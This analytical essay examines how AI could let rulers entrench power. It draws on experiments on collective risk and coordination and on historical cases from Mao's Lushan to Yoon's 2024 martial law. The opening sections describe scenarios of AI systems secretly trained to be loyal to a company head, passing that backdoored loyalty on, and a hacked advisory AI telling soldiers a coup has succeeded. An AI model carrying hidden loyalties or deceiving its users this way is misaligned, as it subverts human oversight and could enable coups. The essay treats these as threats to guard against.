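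Insiders might not know how much power the ruler already has. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of an AI company secretly tells the company's AI systems to make the next generation loyal to him. Each generation passes this loyalty on, and eventually the army buys robots that have it. Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to do this secretly to a prominent system. It expected this to become much easier once AI could do most AI research, partly because outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were checking.

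Hidden loyalty is especially dangerous for insiders who depend on a balance of power. The minister and the general might believe that the ruler had 5 units when he already had 8. In Svolik's terms, a contested dictatorship could become an established one without the insiders ever seeing a power grab that they could punish.

Monitoring makes it riskier to speak out first. If it led each of the ten officials to wait for one more colleague, their thresholds would run from 1 to 10 and nobody would refuse. AI could also search officials' messages for signs of who might go first, and the ruler could transfer only them. A ruler whom everyone is afraid to criticise has always struggled to tell real support from pretence, and AI might make this easier. Forethought adds that many governments have legal powers they seldom use because they lack staff, and that cheap AI labour could let them expand surveillance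 and enforce laws selectively against opponents.

AI could also mislead insiders about each other. Forethought imagines an army in which most personnel take advice from the same AI system. Plotters hack the system and use it to tell all its users at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Officers who oppose the coup may then stand aside because each believes the others have accepted it.

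### What AI could give them

The same technology could help insiders find out what their colleagues really think. A computer system could collect secret pledges such as "I will refuse if at least six others do" and reveal the names only when enough compatible pledges had come in. In the example where the threshold of 1 rises to 2, only the first official refuses openly. But if all ten refuse at once, each has nine companions, which meets everyone's threshold. The system could let them do this even if every official had a threshold of 9. AI could also interview each official in private about which orders he would refuse, then draft a joint statement that most of them could accept.

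The officials would have to trust the system. If each of an official's nine colleagues has a 5% chance of being an informer, there is a 37% chance that at least one of them is. Keeping names secret until enough people had signed would limit the danger, but not if the ruler controlled the system, and he might set up a false one to catch dissenters. Accurate information could also discourage resistance, since an official who learns that only two of his nine colleagues object will probably keep quiet.

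Published limits on AI systems could serve as the kind of signal Weingast describes. Forethought recommends that developers write rules against helping with coups into their model specs, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave and that developers use to train it. It also recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. These rules are mainly meant to make coups harder, but if they are public and inspectors can confirm that they are in force, an attempt to remove them would warn generals, judges and legislators all at once.

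Such a signal would work best if the rule were simple. Inspectors could check whether several senior officials had to approve certain military orders, but it would be harder to check whether an AI system would always obey the law. Forethought also concedes that it isn't clear what AI should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. A leader could also suspend the rules during a war, when objecting might look disloyal. And a warning would be of little use if it came after officials had lost the power to respond.

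AI systems trained to refuse unlawful orders might not face the generals' problem. Thousands of copies of one model would probably respond to an order in much the same way, so no copy would need to wait for another. But a single flaw or hidden instruction could make all of them obey. This is one reason to follow Forethought's advice to use several independent AI developers for military systems.

The people who choose, test and approve these systems would then have much of soldiers' current power to refuse. They would have to use it before the systems entered service, and each might still hesitate to object first. Forethought hopes that powerful people will agree on safeguards before any of them knows who will be able to stage a coup. Anyone who comes to think they are likely to win has less reason to agree.

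## Experiments on cooperation under threat and on hidden dissent

Economists and psychologists have put people into small versions of these problems and paid them according to how they did. In some experiments, a group must make sacrifices together to avoid a shared loss. In others, each person must guess what the rest think or will do. None of the experiments was about lock-in, so applying their results to it requires some argument.

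### Groups facing a shared loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept their remaining money. Otherwise, they lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%. Players knew the probability from the start, and ten groups played at each level of risk.

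Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. But the results at 50% and 10% aren't really failures to cooperate. A player who gave a fair share of €20 to a successful group kept €20. If nobody in a group gave anything, each player would keep an average of €36 at a risk of 10%, €20 at 50%, and €4 at 90%. Groups were therefore clearly better off reaching the target only at 90%, and half of them still missed it, most by a small amount. People who are neither selfish nor distrustful may likewise do little to prevent lock-in if they think it is unlikely.

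Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to contribute. In an experiment published in 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold for catastrophe lay, but that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made no difference. Their 2014 paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, reports an experiment that varied the amount of uncertainty about the threshold.

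Five hundred students each played once, in groups of ten. Each could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. Each player lost €15 if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, which was either 150 or a random number from a range centred on 150. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

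An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, one more chip raises the chance of avoiding the loss by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. Buying is worthwhile only if R is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8. The game resembles a stag hunt if the range is narrower than this and is a prisoner's dilemma if it is wider. The last column below, calculated from the rules, gives each player's average earnings if the group bought enough chips to be certain of avoiding the loss. If nobody bought any chips, each player would have earned €16.

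| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge | Earnings with full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% | €32.50 |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% | €32.25 |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% | €32.00 |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% | €31.75 |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% | €30.00 |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 condition had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the 140-to-160 condition, every group was certain to suffer it. Full cooperation was worth almost the same in both conditions, but each player's incentive to contribute was different.

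### Not knowing which step is irreversible

Entrenchment has a threshold of this kind, and nobody knows where it is. A government might let AI systems take over tax collection, then policing, then command of some army units. At some point the people around the ruler would lose the power to reverse these changes, but they might realise this only afterwards.

Suppose the irreversible step is equally likely to be any of the next 100. Taking one more step then carries a 1% risk of lock-in, so a party that considers only that step will take it unless the loss from lock-in is more than 100 times the gain from the step. If the party knew the irreversible step was among the next five, it would refuse once the loss was more than five times the gain. Each step may therefore look defensible even if taking all of them would be disastrous.

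Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line is proportional to the loss, which gives some grounds for hope. If their players had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would have been at about 158, and even the range from 100 to 200 would have been narrow enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Permanent subjection is a very large loss, so parties who expected to suffer it might hold back despite deep uncertainty, but parties who expected to end up in control would not count the outcome as a loss.

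Players in these games also knew the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) reports an experiment on thresholds with unknown odds, and notes that earlier studies had told people the probability distribution. It also cites evidence that the less people know about the size of a shared resource, the more they tend to overestimate it and take too much. Officials who are unsure how much room they have left before a ruler becomes unassailable may likewise assume they have plenty.

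A warning might help if it came in time and was precise enough. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this with 240 people in groups of six, using Milinski's ten-round game with dollars instead of euros. A group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed, either to $84–156 or to $108–132.

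By the end, nine of the ten groups that had always known the threshold had contributed at least $120, compared with seven of the ten that received the precise warning, four of the ten that received the vague warning and three of the ten that received no warning. The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups in each condition, the difference between seven successes and three could easily be chance. The precise warning also did not make people cautious, since only two of the ten groups that received it reached the average of $22 per person that would have made them completely safe.

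Nobody can yet say that a real government is between nine and eleven steps from the threshold. Clear limits chosen in advance, such as a rule that human officers must command every armed unit, could serve instead. But the players in these experiments feared the threshold because crossing it would itself ruin them, while crossing an agreed limit does no harm unless other people respond.

Talking beforehand seems to help when people mainly need assurance. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others in which, for the first three rounds, the software made three players in each group contribute nothing and the other three contribute the maximum. Once the players could choose for themselves, those who had contributed nothing still gave much less than the others. Far more groups reached the target when players could exchange non-binding pledges, because the richer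 players could signal that they would make up the difference. But in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, pledges became less reliable as the range of possible thresholds widened. A summit at which rival governments promise restraint may therefore work only if they already have good reason to keep the promise.

### Racing in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* let players get ahead of each other, which these threshold games did not, and added a prize for doing it. The 340 people who completed the experiment were recruited online, and each ran a company racing against one other. In every round, a company could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely and advance one and a half steps, with a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.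 The company in front at the end received 100 units, or the two shared them if they were level. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which it had developed unsafely multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

A single unsafe move is tempting because it greatly raises a company's expected payoff unless the rival responds. In a nine-round race, even at the highest level of risk, a company that plays Unsafe once against a rival that never does can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 if both always play Safe. If the rival copies the move in the next round, they finish level and can expect about 54 each.

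The experimenters had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither turned out to be true. People did play Unsafe more often in a 10% condition that the experimenters added later. (One caption gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and the discussion support this one.)

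The more interesting findings come from analyses that the experimenters did not plan in advance. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The link is weaker, and just misses the usual standard of significance, in a different type of regression that allows each pair its own starting tendency. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is thinner. In the most detailed regression, players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. In a simpler regression, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction.

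Players copied each other, as one would expect if defensive entrenchment spread from one power to another. Seeing the other side move first was enough to prompt copying, without any need to like risk or want to dominate anyone. The experiment does not show whether players copied out of fear of losing, out of resentment, or because they assumed the other player knew what to do.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares seven language models with the human players over the first five rounds of the same game. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for three Gemini models. Most of the models also played much more uniformly than people. When a clustering program sorted the games into eleven patterns of play, the human games covered all eleven, while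 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

A one-sentence description of a company's executive could change a model's behaviour more than its position in the race did. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano, when in the lead, played Unsafe in 6% of rounds if the prompt described its executive as cautious and in 63% if it described a risk-taker. Pham and colleagues also tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not run this test on the seven models in the main comparison, which may have understood the game far better.

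These results are a poor guide to what governments would do. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which has language models play games from international relations research, likewise disclaims any direct resemblance to human leaders or states. The results matter more if leaders let such models make decisions or rely on their advice. Two governments that used different models, or described the same situation to them differently, might then get opposite recommendations.

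### Deciding whether to join others

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) tests the theory behind the two generals described above, using a game about currency speculation with all mention of speculation removed. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), reports 25 sessions of 15 students each.

Each student repeatedly chose between a secure payoff of 20 or 50 points and a risky option. The risky option paid Y points, a random number from 10 to 90, but only if enough of the 15 students chose it. In most sessions, 10 had to choose it if Y was 40, and 5 if Y was 60. In some sessions everyone saw Y, while in the others each student saw only a private estimate that could be off by up to 10 points. Applied to a regime, the secure payoff can stand for what an official gets by obeying, the risky option for refusing, and a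 higher Y for a weaker ruler.

As the theory predicts, nearly all students took the secure payoff when Y was low and switched to the risky option once Y was high enough. The table shows where the groups began to succeed, on average, in the main version of the game.

| Secure payoff | Lowest Y at which joining together beats the secure payoff | Predicted with private estimates | Observed with private estimates | Observed when everyone saw Y |
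|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 42 | 44 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 66 | 55 | 53 |

The theory was nearly right when the secure payoff was 20, but the students were much bolder than it predicted when the payoff was 50. Raising the secure payoff made them more cautious, but by less than half as much as predicted. Public information helped them act together, though it moved the switching point by only two or three points on an 80-point scale. Theories in which people's doubts about each other can keep everyone obedient may therefore overstate how hard coordination is.

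But these students had excellent conditions for learning. Each made 160 decisions and, after every set of ten, saw how many people had taken the risk and whether it had succeeded. Groups that first played with a secure payoff of 50, where success took fewer people, went on to coordinate about five points earlier when the secure payoff fell to 20. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that success gave them confidence in each other. Officials deciding whether to refuse an order to cancel an election have probably never practised together, and they may not get another chance if an attempt fails.

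In *Protests as strategic games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied the real decision of whether to join a pro-democracy march in Hong Kong. They asked university students whether they planned to go and how many others they thought would, and paid them for accurate guesses. The day before the march, they told a random subset how many of the others planned to attend. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, while those who learned it would be lower became more likely. This contradicts threshold models, which predict that people become more willing to go when they learn that more others will.

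Free riding explains this well, since a student who hears that thousands will attend can stay at home and still share in the result. Safety in numbers should have had the opposite effect, but the 2016 march was a familiar annual event and attending was not very dangerous. A general who refuses an order to fire on a crowd faces far worse punishment if he is alone, so safety in numbers might matter more to him than it did to the students. The experiment cannot show whether it would outweigh free riding in his case.

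It does bear on the secret pledges that an AI system might collect from officials. Suppose a ruler's plan fails if seven of ten officials refuse to carry it out. An official who learns that all nine others will refuse may conclude that his own refusal is unnecessary. If he learns that exactly six will, he knows the outcome depends on him. A pledge system might do better to tell people only that enough others have signed for their own pledges to count, without revealing any surplus.

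The effect of attending a first protest can also last. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend one march. These students were more likely to attend another a year later, although their political views had not changed. The effect seems to have depended on whether enough people in a student's own circle had also received the incentive. A ruler who prevents insiders from refusing together the first time may therefore also make later refusals less likely.

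### Views that people keep to themselves

People sometimes hold back because they are wrong about what others think. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested this in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020) with 500 young married men in Riyadh. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session agreed.

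The experimenters told a random half of the men the true figure. Every man then chose between a gift card and a service that would help his wife find a job. About 32% of the men who had heard the figure chose the service, compared with 23% of the rest. A few months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. The two groups of wives did not clearly differ in how many had found one.

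Accurate news about other people encouraged action in Riyadh and discouraged it in Hong Kong. The two results are compatible because a man in Riyadh who signed his wife up gained something that his neighbours could not obtain for him, so he had no reason to leave it to them once he knew they would not disapprove. The Saudi government was also encouraging women to work at the time, so the men risked embarrassment rather than arrest. Refusing a ruler's order combines both situations, because the refuser worries about what his colleagues will think and would also prefer that somebody else went first.

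In a dictatorship, measuring private views is difficult because people may not trust a promise of anonymity. Researchers try to get round this with list experiments. For example, 1,000 people might see three harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. Another 1,000 see the same three and a fourth, "I support the president". If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.7, the difference implies that 80% support the president, without anyone having to say whether they do.

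*Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), by Timothy Frye and colleagues, used this method in Russia in early 2015 and estimated that about 80% of Russians supported Vladimir Putin, within ten percentage points of the figure from direct questions. The gaps in China have been larger. In *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019), Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found that support on four common measures was about 25 points lower when measured with lists than with direct questions. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90% of people said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with between 50% and 70% when measured with lists.

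Researchers disagree about how much of such a gap is concealment. Some people may count less carefully when a list is longer. If adding any item lowers the average count by 0.1, true support of 90% will look like 80% even if nobody has lied. Frye and colleagues checked for this with lists whose added item was not sensitive, and found signs of a small bias in that direction. When they repeated the study in the early 2020s, they found larger gaps but warned that the same problem might account for some of them. Fear can also make support look higher than it is, because people who agree with none of the statements would reveal their opposition by answering zero, and may avoid doing so. Carter and colleagues therefore treat their estimates of support as an upper limit.

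The method is also imprecise. If the counts in the example with 2,000 people have a standard deviation of one, the margin of error is about plus or minus nine percentage points, which is as large as the gap in the first Russian study.

Even so, if four-fifths of Russians really did support Putin in 2015, the public's failure to resist him then was mostly not a collective action problem. The Chinese results are more consistent with one, but an official cannot learn from a national average which of his colleagues would join him in opposing the ruler. No list experiment has sampled a ruler's inner circle, whose members have the most reason to hide their views.

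### Stakes, repetition and permanent losers

All these games involved small sums. Heinemann's students earned about €14 to €22 for up to two hours, and Hurlstone's players earned about $20. It isn't clear whether larger stakes would increase or reduce cooperation. Milinski's groups cooperated more when they had more to lose, but a ruler has more to gain from cheating than any of the students did.

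Most of the players also had chances to learn. Barrett and Dannenberg gave theirs five practice rounds before the one that counted. The currency game restarted with each new number, so a group that failed to coordinate could try again a moment later. People could practice preventing lock-in only through exercises in which nobody really lost power.

The experiments also limited the consequences of losing. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each player an extra €20, which could not be contributed, so that nobody would lose their own money even in a catastrophe. In the AI race game, only a winner could suffer the setback. Losers kept what they had earned and had nothing further to fear from the winner, whereas a power that loses a race to entrench might remain at the winner's mercy. An experimenter could model this more closely by letting the winner of an early race set the rules and payoffs for everyone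 else for the rest of the session. That would show whether people move sooner when they fear being shut out, and whether winners ever give the power back.

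## The historical record of rulers who tried to stay in power

Outside the laboratory, people who defy a ruler may die, and so may a ruler who loses power. The historical record shows what people did when they faced these risks.

### How authoritarian leaders have fallen

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counts 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He could establish how 303 of them fell.

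| What ended the leader's rule | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The insiders who removed leaders came from the leader's inner circle, the government or the security forces. Svolik calls all these removals coups, even if no soldiers took part.

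The table shows who brought down the rulers who were overthrown, but not how often insiders try. It leaves out rulers who died naturally in office, lost an election, handed power to an heir or were still ruling when the count ended. If insiders removed 3% of rulers each year and everyone else removed 1%, insiders would account for three quarters of the removals, even though 97% of inner circles left their ruler in place in any given year.

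The rulers who matter most for lock-in are the least likely to appear in the top row of the table. Svolik argues that once a ruler has enough power to ignore his allies, he will probably leave office for reasons unrelated to them. A foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. A ruler with AI soldiers would resemble these men more than he would resemble the average leader in the table.

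The count also misses threats that rulers prevented. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that leaders liberalise when they mainly fear the public and concentrate power when they mainly fear insiders. A decade without visible threats may therefore mean that nobody wanted to remove the ruler, or that he had already made removal impossible.

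### Emergency powers in democracies

An elected leader who wants to stay in power first has to get around the limits on the office. A state of emergency can help the leader do this while appearing to respect the constitution. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that these democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

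That increase is relative, so if a democracy normally had a 2% chance of starting to erode in a given year, an emergency would raise the chance to 3.5%, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting harm. The size of the effect is also uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of countries and the same years but put the increase at 59%. The data contained only 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown, as Lührmann and Rooney explained in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019).

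The link between states of emergency and democratic decline also doesn't prove that emergencies cause the decline. A leader who already plans to dismantle a democracy has good reason to declare an emergency, and a war or a wave of terrorism could lead to both the emergency and the decline. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. They accounted for economic development and inequality, but they could not observe what leaders intended.

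In Turkey, it is hard to separate the effects of emergency rule from those of the gradual weakening of institutions that came before it. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had been weakening the courts, the press and the army for years before some officers tried to overthrow him in 2016. He then declared an emergency, under which his government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000. The emergency made a much larger purge possible, and the failed coup left Erdoğan stronger.

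*Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026) compares Turkey with Hungary, India, Venezuela and South Korea, and concludes that emergencies sped up the decline of democracy but that decline can also happen without them. Since it covers countries chosen from those where democracy had already weakened, it cannot show how often emergencies end well. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of this work describes how Hungary's government ruled from 2015 under successive emergencies over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, often gaining powers unrelated to the crisis at hand. This resembles the pattern in which a temporary defence becomes permanent.

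Officials who wait for a plainly illegal act may wait too long. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* classifies only 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful. Stricter rules don't always help. Declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them, possibly because some leaders skipped the extra step.

### Lushan in 1959 and the vote of 2018

Counts of falls and emergencies reveal little about why particular insiders obeyed. The theories of thresholds and private doubts suggest looking for two conditions in individual cases: whether insiders knew what the others thought, and whether they had an agreed moment to act. Five well-known cases can illustrate these conditions but not test them, because they differ in many other ways, including how strong the ruler was.

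In July 1959 the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party met at Lushan to discuss the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to collectivise farming and industrialise rapidly. Food was already running short. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a private letter to Mao without first organising support. Mao had copies handed out, let the participants discuss the letter for a week, and then denounced it, saying that if the army would not follow him, he would raise another.

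A few officials had backed Peng, but most of the leadership turned on him. The party condemned him and his supporters as an "anti-party clique" and removed him as defense minister, and the government continued the Leap. Tens of millions of people died in the famine.

Everyone at Lushan eventually learned of Peng's criticisms, but Mao chose when they found out, and he turned an argument about grain into a test of loyalty to himself. Public information can help people coordinate to obey as well as to resist. Peng might have done better if he had first counted his allies privately, though it may already have been too late. Svolik cites historians who say that Mao listened to other interests in the party before 1958 and overrode them afterward.

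Mao needed the Central Committee to condemn Peng, the generals to accept a new defense minister, and a huge number of rural officials to take grain from hungry villages. If AI systems had commanded the army and collected the grain, Peng's post would have given him no leverage, and no local official could have ignored a family hiding food. But frightened officials had also wildly exaggerated the harvests. Mao might have learned of the shortage sooner if machines had measured the harvests accurately, though they could not have made him act on it.

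On 11 March 2018, China's legislature, the National People's Congress, voted by 2,958 to 2, with three abstentions, to abolish the president's two-term limit. The Communist Party had made the proposal public two weeks earlier, so everyone knew the question and the date. This gave insiders a shared occasion to oppose the change, but they did not know who else would vote no, and nobody could safely organise to find out.

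It is unclear from the result how many delegates privately objected. The party had vetted them, so many may have sincerely agreed. The vote was also less decisive than it looked, because Xi Jinping's power rests mainly on his leadership of the party and the armed forces, and neither post had a formal term limit. But by making a third term as president legal, the vote removed an obvious signal for insiders to resist.

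The delegates only had to mark a ballot, and AI could not usefully do that for them because the vote was meant to display human consent. AI could take over other work, such as removing online criticism of the change, which China's censors did with both software and staff. A ruler might keep holding such votes long after he stopped needing the voters for anything else.

### Moscow in 1964 and Seoul in 2024

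Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues tried to remove him twice. In 1957 they had a majority in the Presidium, the party's top body, but he insisted that only the much larger Central Committee could dismiss him. The army flew committee members to Moscow, and the committee backed him. In 1964, plotters led by Leonid Brezhnev spent months privately sounding out Central Committee members. They also recruited the head of the KGB, the security service that guarded Khrushchev. In October they called him back from holiday to a Presidium meeting, where his colleagues denounced him. The Central Committee approved his removal the next day.

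The plotters had built the shared knowledge that Peng lacked, and they had chosen when to act. They also risked less, because Khrushchev had demoted his defeated rivals in 1957 instead of shooting them. He was himself allowed to retire on a pension. Svolik counts his removal as a coup, although the party's own bodies voted for it, so the line between a coup and a constitutional change of leader isn't always clear.

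The plot depended on many people staying silent and on Khrushchev's guards cooperating. AI guards loyal to him personally would not have changed sides, and a system that monitored officials' conversations could have exposed the plot while Brezhnev was still looking for support. But even without such a system, another official's bodyguard warned Khrushchev's son about the plot, and Khrushchev did not act on the warning in time. A ruler with AI surveillance would get far more warnings and would still have to decide which to believe.

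South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. An order then banned political activity, and Yoon sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all assembly members demands it, so lawmakers knew when to act, where to go and what to do without consulting each other. Some climbed over fences to get past the police. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law.

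Martial law in South Korea lasted only about six hours, according to The New Indian Express's *South Korea’s top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* (2026). The Israel Democracy Institute credits this outcome to the crowds that gathered, the efforts of parliamentary staff and some hesitation within the security forces.

Most of the lawmakers who voted belonged to the opposition, so they had their own reasons to resist and cannot be compared directly with Mao's or Khrushchev's colleagues. Yoon's inner circle did much less to stop him, and courts are still working out what some of its members did. Prosecutors said that Yoon first called only six ministers, then summoned more at his prime minister's suggestion to give the cabinet a quorum and make the declaration look legitimate. Yoon testified that he had planned a cabinet meeting all along. The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms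 ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026) reports that the judges found the evidence too weak to convict him of lying about this. The Supreme Court had overturned the prime minister's 15-year sentence a week earlier. In July it had upheld a seven-year sentence for Yoon, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

Yoon needed soldiers and police to keep lawmakers out of the building. The motion to lift martial law needed 151 votes in the 300-member assembly, and 190 lawmakers voted for it. If the security forces had kept out 40 of them, it would have failed. Machines that locked the gates at once and identified every lawmaker in the crowd might have done that. Machines designed to obey the constitution over the president's orders might instead have let the lawmakers in faster than the soldiers did.

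### East Germany in 1989

East Germany's opposition was mostly outside the regime, and it surfaced very quickly. In May 1989 the government announced that almost 99% of voters had backed its candidates in local elections. In March 1990, in the first free national election, the former ruling party won about 16%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because by 1990 the old regime had collapsed and voters were choosing how to reunite with West Germany. Even so, the gap is too wide for the first result to have reflected what people thought.

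The protesters had no central organisation, but they had a regular time and place to gather. People met for prayers in Leipzig on Monday evenings and then marched, and each march showed everyone how many others were willing to come. About 70,000 people marched on 9 October, despite rumours that the police would shoot. The security forces stood aside, and the crowds in the following weeks were much larger. On 17 October, the Politburo forced out the party leader, Erich Honecker, in a unanimous vote that included his own.

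Thresholds and hidden preferences explain this sequence well, but East Germany's rulers had also lost Soviet military support. Soviet troops had crushed an uprising there in 1953 and might have used tanks against these crowds too, but Mikhail Gorbachev was not going to order it.

East Germany had about 91,000 full-time secret police officers, roughly one for every 180 people, and many more informers. They could not save the regime, because that still required someone to order thousands of policemen, soldiers and factory militiamen to fire, and required those men to obey. Some militiamen had already refused to turn out. AI could do much of the secret police's reading and listening at little cost, and might pick out the few people willing to march first. Armed machines could remove doubts about whether troops would obey an order to fire, although someone would still have to give it.

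### Facial recognition and protest in China

Most of the direct evidence about AI comes from facial recognition, an earlier technology, and concerns protesters rather than insiders. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with police contracts for facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

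It was harder to tell whether the technology reduced unrest, because police bought more of it in places prone to unrest. Some weather makes protest more likely when there is unrest elsewhere in the country, and police purchases do not affect the weather. Beraja and colleagues found that this weather produced less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition. An extra standard deviation of past purchases cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. Cameras alone had no clear effect, but a larger combined stock of cameras and facial recognition cut the weather's effect by more than half. Facial recognition bought by bodies such as banks and hospitals made no clear difference, which suggests that differences in wealth or in how well places are run do not explain the result.

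The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the main result that runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Purchases of facial recognition, unlike the weather, did not vary by chance, so police who bought it may also have changed their methods in other ways. Censorship could have distorted the data on unrest, which came from news reports, but similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest make this less likely. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

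They also found that police forces hired fewer people a year after buying the technology, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a modest early sign of a regime replacing the people it relies on. Companies that won police contracts after unrest later produced more software, including for ordinary customers, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression therefore helped pay for better tools, the kind of feedback that lock-in escape velocity requires, though on a tiny scale.

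A follow-up, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,636 export deals between 2008 and 2021, of which China made 250 and the United States 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. Mature democracies were not, and purchases of other advanced technologies showed no such pattern. The surveillance purchases coincided with a wider weakening of democratic institutions, but they may not have caused it. As with emergency powers, a government that was already increasing its control may have bought the technology for that purpose. Both studies end before police could use today's AI systems, which can read messages and reports as well as recognise faces.

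### What past falls imply for rulers with fewer helpers

Svolik's figures give a rough measure of how much past rulers had to fear from the people who worked for them. If insiders had removed no one and nothing else had changed, 98 of the 303 falls would remain. Many uprisings also succeeded because of people inside the regime. In Romania in 1989, the army stopped using force against the crowds, and Nicolae Ceauşescu was under arrest within days. If we also leave out uprisings and public pressure, 36 falls remain, about an eighth of the total. These include assassinations, and some of the assassins may have been insiders too.

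Regimes whose rulers were safe from their colleagues might still fall, because those rulers would have more time to start wars, fall ill or choose a bad successor. They would also depend on new people, such as the engineers who maintain their AI systems, and the systems themselves might fail or turn on them. Past regimes offer no evidence about how often that would happen.

The historical record is a better guide to a period when AI does only part of a regime's work than to one when it does nearly all of it. Officials and soldiers could still stop a ruler while he depended on them, provided they knew each other's views and had time to act. South Korea's rule that the assembly can lift martial law by vote worked because the president's order had to pass through people who could hesitate while the assembly voted. The same rule would do little if the president alone controlled the machines guarding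 the assembly.

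## The historical record of agreements to hold back

Rival states have sometimes promised each other not to take an advantage within reach. These promises are the nearest historical parallel to an agreement not to entrench power. Their relevance depends on whether the leading power gave anything up, whether the others could detect cheating, and whether the deal locked in an unequal order.

### Why such agreements are rare

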